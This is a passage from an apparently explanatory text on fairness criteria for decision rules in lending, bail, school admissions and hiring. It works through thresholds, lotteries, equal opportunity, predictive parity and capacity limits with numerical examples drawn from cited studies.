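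A common threshold on a score can also hold groups to different standards of risk. COMPAS scores in Broward County ignored sex, and women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who detained everyone with a 7 would hold women to a stricter standard than men. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that the prediction should account for sex, which in practice means a different score threshold for each sex.

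They also concede that a decision may do more harm in one group than in another. If detaining a black defendant did more damage to society than detaining a white one, that could justify separate thresholds even if they were applied to the true risk. A decision-maker's aversion to uncertainty, a shortage of money to lend, or effects on third parties might also justify separate thresholds.

The remaining disagreement is about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty. Corbett-Davies and Goel take the distribution of risk as mostly given, since designers usually have to work with the data that exist. Hardt and colleagues assume that the lender can collect better data and want to give it a reason to do so. A gap under a common, accurate standard is weak evidence of discrimination, but it does mean that qualified people in one group are refused more often. Whether the lender should pay to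 reduce that gap depends largely on whether it can collect data that would do so.

### When the law requires a common threshold

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, the unequal effect of a neutral rule. Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fairness in AI* that the test for disparate treatment is whether the decision would change if only the characteristic changed. Group-specific thresholds fail this test because they explicitly make the decision depend on the characteristic. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in all credit transactions, so an American lender that sets thresholds by race or sex takes a serious legal risk.

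European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. A neutral rule that disadvantages a group may count as indirect discrimination, but it can be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. This justification may therefore be available for a common threshold that leaves a gap between groups, but generally not for separate thresholds.

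The United States has been moving towards common thresholds. In 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. In April 2025 an executive order made enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority for federal agencies. As of 2026, a lender that sets separate thresholds by race still runs a serious legal risk, while federal agencies put little pressure on lenders to close the gap that a common threshold leaves.

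Courts have been more open to using group membership in the prediction itself. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a risk tool's use of sex because it made the tool more accurate. The defendant had argued that this use violated due process, and the court did not rule on equal protection.

Legislators have occasionally tried to require equal error rates. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded edition of the 2018 paper, cite a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required them across groups for pretrial risk tools. The requirement never became law. Combined with a ban on separate thresholds, it would have limited courts to the points where the groups' curves cross, unless they changed the score. A lender today can still change the score, for example with the method of Chen and colleagues, which does not require knowing an applicant's group.

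### Scores with only a few values

Many institutions reduce a score to a few bands. Take a lender that sees only whether an applicant is in the low, middle or high band. In group 0, 20% of qualified people are in the low band, 30% in the middle and 50% in the high one. In group 1 the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Each group can then have only four true-positive rates:

| Bands accepted | TPR, group 0 | TPR, group 1 |
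|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| High | 50% | 30% |
| High and middle | 80% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Even with a separate threshold for each group, the lender can match the rates only at 0% and 100%. It could reach 30% in both groups by accepting only the middle band of group 0 and the high band of group 1, but that would not be a threshold rule, because it rejects group 0's best applicants while accepting weaker ones.

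If the lender tolerates a gap of ten percentage points between the groups' rates, it can accept the high band in group 0, for a rate of 50%, and the high and middle bands in group 1, for a rate of 60%. Every other pair of thresholds that accepts some people and refuses others leaves a larger gap, so a tolerance of five points would not be enough.

A lottery can remove the gap entirely. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, describes how choosing at random between two thresholds reaches every point on the straight line between them in the ROC plot. To get a target rate r between two attainable rates L and U, the lender uses the more lenient threshold with probability

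(r − L)/(U − L)

For a target of 50% in group 1, this is (50 − 30)/(60 − 30), or two-thirds. The lender accepts everyone in the high band and accepts each middle-band applicant with probability two-thirds. If the lender instead tossed a fair coin for each middle-band applicant, the rate would be 45%, within five points of group 0's 50%.

The lottery works only because the two groups face different rules. If the law requires the same rule for both, let l, m and h be the chances of acceptance in the low, middle and high bands. The gap in true-positive rates is

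(0.2l + 0.3m + 0.5h) − (0.4l + 0.3m + 0.3h) = 0.2(h − l)

It is zero only if the high and low bands have the same chance. If the middle band's chance also lies between those two, all three must be equal, and the score does not affect the decision.

The lender can often avoid the lottery by going back to the original score. Bands usually come from a finer estimate of risk, and setting thresholds inside a band can equalise the rates. The finer score also makes one kind of abuse easier to detect. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a designer who draws the bands separately for each group can keep them calibrated while starting the "high risk" band at a lower risk for one group. A judge who detains everyone in that band would detain people from that group while releasing equally risky people from the other.

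### Objections to random decisions

A lottery treats two people with identical files differently, and a refused applicant cannot learn anything useful from being told that the draw was random. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that randomness is sometimes the only fair way to distribute something scarce and indivisible. This argument suits a single organ or a last university place better than loans, because the lender in the example could accept the whole middle band if it were willing to bear the cost.

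The lottery also applies only to group 1. Middle-band applicants in that group have a two-thirds chance of approval, while the lender refuses all those in group 0. A refused applicant from group 0 could reasonably object to being excluded from the lottery.

In practice, applicants can improve their chances by applying again. Someone who applies twice has an 8/9 chance of winning at least once. If everyone in group 1's middle band applied twice, the group's true-positive rate would rise from 50% to about 57%, and the groups' rates would no longer be equal. A loan officer could also rerun the draw to help a friend. The lender can prevent both by drawing once for each applicant and keeping the result.

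The lottery equalises the rates only on average. If group 1 has 40 repayers, 12 of them are in the middle band. The lender expects to accept eight of those 12, but the actual number will vary, so the group's true-positive rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. A small lender may get nearly the same equality, with fewer complaints, by using a fixed rule and tolerating a small gap between the rates.

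### Why equalised odds is harder to attain

Equalised odds places two conditions on each pair of thresholds, where equal opportunity places only one, so a continuous score no longer guarantees that some pair will satisfy it. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) study when a rule that always gives the same answer to the same features can satisfy equalised odds with unlimited data.

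One of their theorems concerns predictions of a quantity, such as income, and a protected attribute that can take many values, such as the ethnic make-up of a district. The data follow

X = qA + E_X

H = bA + E_H

Y = cX + dH + E_Y

where X is a feature the predictor sees, H is one it does not see, and the E terms are independent noise. Tang and Zhang prove that no linear prediction that uses X can satisfy equalised odds if X influences Y, the attribute and the outcome are related, and at most one of two noise terms follows a bell curve. Those terms are E_X and the combination E_Y + dE_H. Giving the attribute A its own weight in the prediction does not help.

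Tang and Zhang give a necessary and sufficient condition for yes-or-no decisions. Both decisions must occur in every group, and among people with the same outcome, the feature profiles that the rule accepts must make up the same share of each group. They consider this very restrictive, because a rule that aims at accuracy doesn't choose profiles to equalize these shares.

With continuous features, a fixed rule can meet the condition by imitating a lottery. A lender could use a late decimal place of the score in place of a coin flip, because that digit carries almost no information about repayment. Such a rule does not contradict the theorem, but it still involves the cherry-picking that Favier and Calders describe.

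Openly random rules avoid the difficulty. Tang and Zhang prove that, under mild assumptions, an informative prediction can always satisfy equalised odds if it is allowed to be random, whether it predicts a quantity or a yes-or-no decision. On simulated data, a statistical test almost always detected a violation when a neural network's output was deterministic, but often found none when the output was partly random. However, they warn that random predictions may have harmful social effects.

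Tang and Zhang also prove that building equalised odds into training can never do worse than adjusting a finished classifier, and can do better. This is compatible with the proof by Hardt and colleagues that adjustment afterwards can be optimal, because Hardt and colleagues adjust the true probability. Tang and Zhang adjust a yes-or-no decision, which has already discarded most of the model's information. A lender that plans to adjust its model later should therefore keep the model's score.

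### Rules that must beat a constant decision

Refusing everyone satisfies equal opportunity, but no lender needs a model for that. Pinzón and colleagues ask when a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and also be more accurate than both constant decisions. The accuracy to beat, which they call trivial accuracy, is

max { P(Y = 0), P(Y = 1) }

If 70% of applicants are unqualified, for example, refusing everyone is right 70% of the time.

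When the features determine the outcome, equal opportunity and accuracy are always compatible, because a perfect classifier has equal true-positive rates. Pinzón and colleagues prove that when the features leave some uncertainty, there are populations for which no classifier with equal opportunity is more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome. This holds even with unlimited data, group-specific rules and randomized predictions. Earlier proofs of such a conflict also required the classifier to protect the privacy of the people in its training data, but their proof does not need this requirement.

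Their smallest example has one feature with two values. Scaled up to 800 applicants, it looks like this:

| Group and feature | Applicants | Chance of being qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, feature 0 | 300 | 45% |
| Group 0, feature 1 | 100 | 75% |
| Group 1, feature 0 | 200 | 75% |
| Group 1, feature 1 | 200 | 80% |

If the lender accepts everyone, 65% of its decisions are correct. Without a fairness requirement, it could raise this to 68.75% by refusing the 300 applicants with a 45% chance of being qualified. Under equal opportunity, it must also refuse the same share of qualified people in group 1, where everyone has at least a 75% chance. Even if it starts with the weakest applicants in each group, 59% of the people it refuses will be qualified, so any refusals add more mistakes than they remove.

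The conflict can also make refusing everyone the better choice. For example, suppose two groups have 100 applicants each. Everyone in group 0 has a 40% chance of being qualified. In group 1, 20 people have a 60% chance and 80 have a 10% chance. On average, 40 people in group 0 and 20 in group 1 are qualified, so refusing all 200 applicants is the right decision for 70% of them.

The most accurate rule accepts the 20 people with a 60% chance. Twelve of them are qualified and eight are not, so accuracy rises to 72%. But the true-positive rate is 60% in group 1 and zero in group 0, where the lender rejects all 40 qualified people because it cannot tell them from the rest.

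To match the 60% rate, the lender has to accept 60 people from group 0 at random, of whom 24 are qualified and 36 are not. That adds 12 mistakes in group 0 and avoids only four in group 1, so accuracy falls to 66%. A lower target rate reduces both numbers in proportion, and a higher one requires accepting people in group 1 who have only a 10% chance of being qualified. No rule with equal rates beats 70%. If the rates could differ by five points, the lender could beat 70%, but would avoid only a third of a mistake per 200 applicants.

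Pinzón and colleagues also show that compatibility is guaranteed when each group contains some people with a chance above 50% and some with a chance below it. If refusing everyone is more accurate than accepting everyone, the lender can accept a few people with chances above 50% in each group, in proportions that make the true-positive rates equal. Each of these acceptances improves accuracy on average. If accepting everyone is more accurate, the lender can instead refuse a few people with chances below 50% in each group. The last two examples don't meet the condition, because group 0 in the last one has nobody above 50% and group 1 in the one before has nobody below it.

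The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and for a given population one can find the exact boundary. Let q₀ and q₁ be the shares of all applicants who are qualified members of each group, and p₀ and p₁ the highest chance of being qualified in each group. If the lender starts from refusing everyone and raises both true-positive rates by the same small amount, the qualified share of the people it accepts is

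(q₀ + q₁) / (q₀/p₀ + q₁/p₁)

For the two groups of 100, this is 0.3/(0.5 + 0.167), or 45%. A rule with equal opportunity improves on refusing everyone only if accepting people at that level is worthwhile. Accepting people improves accuracy only above 50%, so such a rule is no more accurate than refusing everyone.

### When the costs are different

A lender cares about profit, so accepting an applicant may be profitable above some other probability of repayment, c. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default costs c, so the expected profit is zero when the chance of repayment is exactly c. Refusing everyone earns zero whatever the value of c. For the same 200 applicants, the table compares the most profitable rule without a fairness requirement with two fair rules, one that accepts 60% of qualified people in both groups and one that accepts everyone.

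| Break-even probability c | No requirement | Fair rule with 60% TPR | Accept everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −4 | −40 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | −20 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 28 | 40 |

The fair rule accepts 80 people, of whom 36 are qualified, so it becomes profitable once c falls below 0.45, where a default costs about 82% of what a repaid loan earns. When c is 0.4, fairness doesn't reduce the lender's profit, because the lender breaks even on the 60 people it accepts from group 0. Below 0.2, the best fair rule is to accept everyone, which makes the model as useless as when the best fair rule is to reject everyone.

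Real lenders usually need a high chance of repayment. The textbook lender needed 86% and the lender in the credit-score study 82%. The argument behind the guarantee still holds if c replaces 50%, but the condition is harder to meet because each group must contain some people whose chance of repaying is above 82% or 86%. If a lender's data are too limited to identify any such people in one group, it may have no profitable rule that satisfies equal opportunity.

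Pinzón and colleagues leave open whether the conflict arises only when the population is already unfair in some sense. The conflict does not require unequal base rates. If the 80 weaker applicants in group 1 had a 35% chance of being qualified instead of 10%, 40% of each group would be qualified. Refusing everyone would be right 60% of the time, and no rule with equal opportunity would do better, because fewer than half, 48%, of the people it accepted first would be qualified.

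In that case, the information about the two groups is not equally good. In the original example, a new feature might split group 0 into 50 people with a 60% chance of repaying and 50 with a 20% chance, which leaves the group's base rate at 40%. The lender can now accept the 20 strongest applicants in group 1 and a random 40 of the 50 strongest in group 0. Both true-positive rates are then 60%, and accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, one percentage point below the best possible without a fairness requirement.

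## Limited places, later decisions and other requirements

A lender with enough money can accept more people from one group without refusing anyone in the other. When a programme has a fixed number of places, accepting more people from one group means accepting fewer from the other, so poor information about one group reduces the other group's chances as well.

### One hundred places

Suppose a school programme has 100 places. Group 0 has 100 children who would succeed in it, and the entrance test identifies all of them. Group 1 has 10 such children among 1,000, and the test doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Without a fairness requirement, the programme gives all its places to the 100 children from group 0 and rejects everyone in group 1, including the 10 who would succeed.

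To equalise the true-positive rates, the programme has to admit children from group 1 at random. Reaching 1% of that group's qualified children takes 10 places, or 1% of all its children, while reaching 1% of group 0's takes one place. The programme must therefore admit ten children from group 1 for each child from group 0, so its 100 places go to about 9 children from group 0 and 91 from group 1, of whom about one is qualified. The true-positive rate is then 9% in both groups, and the number of qualified children in the programme falls from 100 to 10. Allowing the rates to differ by five percentage points raises that number only to 14.5.

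The loss has no upper limit. If group 1's qualified children were hidden among 10,000 children instead of 1,000, the programme would admit about one qualified child in total. The loss also occurs when base rates are equal. If each group has 1,000 children, 10 of them qualified, and there are 10 places, the requirement cuts the expected number of qualified children admitted from 10 to 0.2.

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, studied this problem in general. They define a requirement's price of fairness as the best result possible without it divided by the best result possible with it, and show that this ratio can be unbounded. Their proofs concern max-min fairness, which maximises the proportion of a group's members who are both qualified and accepted, in the group where that proportion is lowest. If all groups have the same base rate and would all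 benefit from more places, the best rule under max-min fairness is also the best under equal opportunity.

They also prove that under these conditions equal opportunity can be stricter than demographic parity. If high scores are more common in one group because the model predicts better there, equal opportunity gives places to a larger share of the other group. In the 2003 credit simulation, by contrast, demographic parity cost more than equal opportunity.

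In one of the paper's simulations, two equally large groups had the same base rate, about 23 qualified people per 10,000, and there were 100 places per 10,000 people. (The paper gives these counts per 1,000, which does not match its rates.) The best unconstrained rule gave every place to the better-predicted group and selected 1.6 qualified people. The equal opportunity rule gave that group about a quarter of the places and selected 1.1. In another simulation, with places for 15% of the population and different score distributions, the loss was only about 8%.

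### Achievable equal opportunity

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a weaker criterion, achievable equal opportunity, which leaves out qualified people whom the programme could not have reached. For each group, they calculate how many qualified people the programme would accept if that group got all the places. The criterion requires the number of them actually accepted to be the same fraction of this maximum in every group. If there are places for everyone, the maximum is all the qualified people in the group, and the criterion becomes ordinary equal opportunity.

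In the school example, the maximum is 100 for group 0. For group 1 it is 1, because 100 random places would reach one qualified child on average. The two fractions are equal when each group gets 50 places.

| Rule | Places, group 0 | Places, group 1 | Qualified children admitted | TPR, group 0 | TPR, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Equal opportunity | 9.1 | 90.9 | 10 | 9% | 9% |
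| Achievable equal opportunity | 50 | 50 | 50.5 | 50% | 5% |

With m groups, the new criterion always keeps at least 1/m of the best possible number. A programme that splits its places equally can give each group at least 1/m of that group's maximum, because it fills the first places with the strongest candidates. These maximums add up to at least the best unconstrained result. The bound is tight, and the example with two groups comes close to it.

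The drawback is a gap of 45 percentage points in the true-positive rates. A qualified child in group 1 is one-tenth as likely to be selected as one in group 0, only because the test works badly for group 1. Hardt and colleagues wanted the decision-maker to bear the burden of bad predictions, but this criterion shifts much of it back to the applicants.

The achievable version keeps some of the incentive to improve the test. If a better test identified all 10 qualified children in group 1, the programme could fill all 100 places with qualified children under any of the three rules. That is a gain of 90 under equal opportunity, 49.5 under the achievable version and nothing without a requirement. But an auditor can no longer check the criterion from groups, decisions and outcomes alone. The auditor also needs the scores, because the maximum for each group depends on the model. This also means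 that a programme with a worse test for group 1 is held to a lower standard for that group.

Bachmat and Livni Navon also adapt proportional fairness, a standard from the theory of resource allocation. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' success rates, weighted by group size, so a group with very few successes strongly affects the result but does not determine it alone. With two equally large groups, it achieves at least half of the highest possible number of successes. In the simulation with 100 places per 10,000 people, it split the places about evenly and found 1.3 qualified people, compared with 1.1 under equal opportunity and 1.6 without a requirement.

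### One threshold and a hard limit

If the programme must also use a common threshold, a limit on places leaves it almost no choice. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested such a rule on data about income, reoffending and diabetes. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of the false-negative rate, the false-positive rate and the gap in true-positive rates, then raised it if necessary to meet a limit of 25% of people selected. The limit alone determined the threshold in 81% of 9,000 combinations of data, models and weights.

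| Data | Groups compared | Share of target cases selected | Gap in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Women and men | 70% | 25 points |
| COMPAS | African-American defendants and others | 41% | 32 points |
| Diabetes | People over and under 80 | 44% | 1 point |

When Singh and colleagues put more weight on narrowing the gap in the COMPAS data, it shrank from 19.5 to 16.4 points on average, but the share of target cases selected also fell, from 32.5% to 26.2%. With a single threshold, that share can fall only if the threshold rises, so the rule narrowed the gap by leaving places empty. Raising the limit on places from 10% to 40% of people increased the average share of target cases selected from 26% to 68% and reduced the average gap from 14 to 11 points.

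Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness goals must be subordinate to capacity limits. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that a single threshold that fills every place is fixed, whatever weight fairness is given. Group-specific thresholds would still leave a choice about who gets the places. Their comparison with equalised odds is also unconvincing, because the version they tested did about as well as handing out places at random. If a score is informative in both groups, a properly optimised rule with equal error rates does better than that.

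### Admission followed by hiring

A decision that treats two groups alike can still lead to unequal results if somebody else makes the next decision. *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018) models a college that admits students and an employer that hires its graduates. Each student has a type, T, which measures how valuable they would be to the employer. Types follow a bell curve in each group, and the two curves differ in average, spread or both.

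The college sees an exam score, which is the student's type plus random noise, and admits everyone who scores above a threshold, which may differ by group. Admitted students receive a grade, which is their type plus separate noise. The employer knows each graduate's group and grade, the college's thresholds, and how types are distributed in each group. It hires a graduate if their expected type, given all this, is at least the cost of hiring, C.

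Kannan and colleagues define equal opportunity over the whole process and for each type separately:

P(admitted and hired | T = t, A = 0) = P(admitted and hired | T = t, A = 1) for every t

The ordinary criterion compares one average per group, so good chances for some qualified people can make up for poor chances for others. The type-by-type version is stricter because it rules this out. But it does not guarantee the ordinary criterion, because the group with the stronger qualified students can still have a higher true-positive rate due to infra-marginality.

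Suppose types average 60 in group 0 and 50 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. The noise in exams and grades also has a standard deviation of 10, the employer's cost is 60, and the college admits everyone who scores at least 60. A student of type 60 then has a 50% chance of admission in either group. Because grades are noisy, the employer also takes the group's average into account. It hires graduates with a grade of at least 51.6 from group 0 and at least 61.6 from group 1. The type-60 student's chance of being admitted and hired is therefore 40% in group 0 and 22% in group 1.

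The college can try to compensate with separate thresholds, but if it admits group 1 more leniently, the employer learns less from those students' admission and asks for a higher grade. No threshold for group 1 raises the type-60 student's chance above about 23%. The college can equalise the chances of type-60 students by making admission harder for group 0. With thresholds of 66.6 for group 0 and 56 for group 1, the chance is 23% in both groups, and for any other type it differs between the groups by at most about five percentage points.

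Those thresholds depend on the employer's cost. If the cost is 65 instead of 60, a student of type 65 has a 29% chance in group 0 and an 11% chance in group 1. Kannan and colleagues prove that if the type distributions differ and both exams and grades are noisy, no admission thresholds satisfy their criterion for every cost in a range, however narrow, unless the college admits nobody. A college faces such a range if its graduates apply to several employers or if it doesn't know an employer's cost exactly.

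In the proof, a student's chance of a job is the chance of admission times the chance of a good enough grade. If this product is the same in both groups at every cost in the range, then as the cost rises it must also change at the same rate in both. For very able students, whom the college admits at almost any threshold, the rates can match only if the employer requires the same grade from both groups. The employer can do this at every cost in the range only if admitted students have the same distribution of types in both groups. This is impossible because admission removes hardly anyone from the top of either bell curve, so the original difference between the groups remains there.

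For a single known cost, Kannan and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that their criterion cannot be met. Ordinary equal opportunity can be met in that case, because the college can raise the threshold for the group with the higher true-positive rate until the rates match.

A college might instead want employers to ignore group membership. For one known cost, it can always achieve this by admitting group 1 so selectively that the same grade is equally convincing from either group. In the example, that requires a threshold of 73.6 for group 1, while group 0's stays at 60. The employer then hires anyone with a grade of at least 51.6, but so few students from group 1 are admitted that one of type 60 now has only a 7% chance of being admitted and hired.

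In the model, the college can avoid this problem in two ways. If exams measured types exactly, it could admit only students whose type was at least the highest cost in the range, and every employer would hire all of them. If exams are noisy, the college can withhold grades and set a common threshold so high that employers hire every graduate. Being hired then depends only on admission, and students of the same type have the same chance of being admitted.

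If an employer's cost is 60, a threshold of 62.2 is high enough. A student of type 60 then has a 41% chance in either group, slightly better than group 0's chance when the college reported grades. To satisfy every employer with a cost of up to 65, the threshold has to be 74.2, and the student's chance falls to 8%. Kannan and colleagues point out that several top business schools withhold grades, and that less selective colleges could not use this solution.

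The theorem depends heavily on how the employer behaves. In the model, the employer openly uses group membership and aims only to maximize expected value. If it applied the same grade requirement to everyone, a common admission threshold would satisfy the type-by-type criterion whatever the employer's hiring cost. Banning the use of group membership in hiring would therefore do more in this model than any admissions policy, provided employers could not infer group membership from other information. The model also assumes that college does not make students more valuable and that exams and grades are unbiased.

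### Predictive parity

An employer or lender may care more about what share of the people it accepts are qualified. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and predictive parity requires it to be the same in every group.

The base rate, p, links the PPV to the true-positive rate. Qualified people whom the lender accepts make up p · TPR of a group, and unqualified people whom it accepts make up (1 − p) · FPR. Therefore

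PPV = p · TPR / [p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR]

and solving for the false-positive rate gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · TPR

Suppose a lender wants a true-positive rate of 60% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50% and 20%.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and accepted | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
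| Unqualified and accepted | 75 of 500 (15%) | 30 of 800 (3.75%) |
| Qualified, of those accepted | 300 of 375 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |

Equal opportunity and predictive parity both hold, but the false-positive rates have to be 15% and 3.75%. If the false-positive rates were equal as well, the formula would require equal base rates, unless the lender accepted no unqualified people.

This is the core of a result that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores in work from 2016 and 2017. Kannan and colleagues summarise both results as showing that a decision-maker cannot in general equalise both error rates and also satisfy predictive parity or calibration. Kannan and colleagues' own theorem rules out a version of equal opportunity even when nothing else is required.

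A short calculation shows why the conflict also affects scores. If a score is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified and so on, its average in each group equals the group's base rate. Suppose the average score is a among qualified people and b among unqualified people, in both groups. Then

p = p · a + (1 − p) · b

has to hold for two different values of p, which is possible only if a = 1 and b = 0. The score would have to predict every outcome perfectly. If only the qualified people's averages have to match, as in equal opportunity, b can differ between the groups and the conflict disappears. With a = 0.8, for example, b is 0.2 at a base rate of 50% and 0.05 at a base rate of 20%.

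These theorems explain part of the dispute about COMPAS, which wrongly rated black defendants high-risk at a higher rate than white defendants. Its scores were about equally predictive for both races, but the groups' reoffending rates differed, so at least one of the two error rates had to differ.

A given lender may be unable to satisfy both equal opportunity and predictive parity, even though the two are compatible in principle. The rates in the table require a score that separates the qualified from the unqualified much better in group 1, but in the earlier bell-curve example the score separates them better in group 0. At a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups, 92% of the people accepted from group 0 repay, compared with 68% of those accepted from group 1. Because group 0 has both the higher base rate and the better score, its PPV is higher at every shared true-positive rate, so no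 pair of fixed thresholds satisfies both criteria.

The lender could equalize the two groups' PPVs by making worse decisions about group 0. To lower that group's PPV to 68% without changing its true-positive rate, the lender would have to lend to 36% of the group's defaulters instead of 7%, which would benefit nobody in group 1.

### Decisions from calibrated scores

Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity once the lender turns them into decisions. For example, the earlier lender had perfect scores because it knew everyone's true chance of repaying, and it accepted everyone with a chance above 50%. In group 0, 66 of the 80 people it accepted would repay (83%), compared with only 42 of the 60 in group 1 (70%). The rates differed because more of group 0's accepted applicants had a 90% chance of repaying and more of group 1's had a 60% chance.

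Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, contrast this with equalised odds and demographic parity, which any common threshold preserves if the score already satisfies them. They use a stricter form of predictive parity that also requires the share of qualified people among those refused to be the same in each group.

Their method finds which pairs of these two shares a rule could produce in each group. For a given number of acceptances, the lender gets the most reliable ones by accepting the highest scores, with a lottery at the boundary if necessary. It can get any less reliable result by mixing in random decisions. A rule that treats neither group uniformly can satisfy the criterion only with a pair that is possible in both groups, and the most accurate such rule uses a pair on the edge of the overlap. This rule usually needs a lottery in at least one group.

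Predictive parity can work against equal opportunity. If the lender with perfect information accepts only people with a 90% chance of repaying, then in both groups 90% of those it accepts repay and 45% of those it refuses would have repaid, so even the strict form of predictive parity holds. But the lender accepts 54 of 72 repayers in group 0 (75%) and 18 of 54 in group 1 (33%), so the gap in true-positive rates grows from 14 percentage points to 42.

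Benger and Ligett applied their method to COMPAS scores, where a positive decision means predicting that a defendant will reoffend. The most accurate rule with predictive parity was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the best rule without it. The rule with parity was very close to one that flags white defendants with a score of 7 or more and all other defendants with a score of 6 or more. The lower threshold for non-white defendants probably widens the gap in wrongful high-risk ratings that started the dispute over COMPAS.

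They also looked for the rule that came closest to equalised odds while keeping predictive parity, and on these data it was the same rule. A court that insisted on predictive parity could therefore get no closer to equalised odds by their measure, the average difference between each group's error rates and the overall ones.

### A cap on loans to defaulters

A bank may instead want to limit the share of defaulters who get loans. This is easier to combine with equal opportunity, because the limit doesn't require anything to be equal across groups. Fan and colleagues look for the rule with the highest overall true-positive rate that keeps the combined false-positive rate within a cap (α) and the gap in true-positive rates between groups within a tolerance (ε). They call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after a classical result in statistics about minimising one type of error while capping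 the other.

Refusing everyone would satisfy both limits, so the useful part of their theorem is the form of the best rule. For each applicant, the bank divides how common the applicant's features are among repayers in their group by how common those features are among the group's defaulters. The best rule accepts everyone whose result, called the likelihood ratio, exceeds a threshold for their group.

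The theorem requires the features to have a probability density among the repayers and among the defaulters of each group. The likelihood ratio must vary continuously, without many people at a single value, and no sizeable share of applicants may have features that occur only among repayers or only among defaulters. A score with only a few bands fails the continuity condition, so the bank would need lotteries.

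The two thresholds exist because the two limits relate them in opposite ways. If the bank uses exactly the cap, it can lower one group's threshold only by raising the other's, but if it keeps the gap at exactly ε, it has to raise or lower both together. On a plot of one threshold against the other, the first condition therefore gives a curve that slopes down and the second a curve that slopes up, and the best rule is where they cross. If the best rule under the cap alone already has a gap of at most ε, the bank can use that rule.

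Fan and colleagues give an example with 25% of people in each combination of group and outcome. In both groups, scores average 0 for defaulters and 4 for repayers, but the standard deviation is 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. The cap and the tolerance are both 10%.

| Rule | Threshold, group 0 | Threshold, group 1 | TPR, group 0 | TPR, group 1 | FPR, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 98% | 75% | 14% |
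| Cap only | 2.56 | 2.56 | 93% | 68% | 10% |
| Cap and tolerance | 3.20 | 2.53 | 79% | 69% | 10% |

The last rule satisfies both limits, but almost all of the change comes from refusing more repayers in group 0. Their acceptance rate drops by about 14 percentage points, while the rate for repayers in group 1 rises by less than half a point. The cap causes this because group 1's score is so noisy that accepting a few more of its repayers also means accepting many defaulters, and group 0 has hardly any accepted defaulters left to remove in exchange. Under the last rule, 20% of defaulters in group 1 get loans, compared with less than 0.1% in group 0.

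A regulator who found that difference unacceptable could apply the 10% cap to each group separately. With continuous scores, the bank could still comply, but the true-positive rates in the example would fall to 62% and 52%.

The best rule under these two limits has a practical advantage over predictive parity when the economy changes. Suppose a recession raises the overall share of defaulters but doesn't change the score distributions of repayers and defaulters or the mix of groups within each. Fan and colleagues prove that the best thresholds then stay the same. The PPV would change in both groups, usually by different amounts, so a lender committed to predictive parity would have to find new thresholds.

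With real data, the bank has to estimate the thresholds, so it can satisfy the limits only with high probability. Fan and colleagues' algorithms work with the scores of any standard model. They train the model on half of the records and use the ranked scores in the other half to choose thresholds high enough to allow for sampling error. A cap of 10%, with a 5% chance of exceeding it in a given group, requires at least 29 defaulters from that group in the second half of the data. A cap of 1% requires at least 299, and a bank may not have that many from a small minority.
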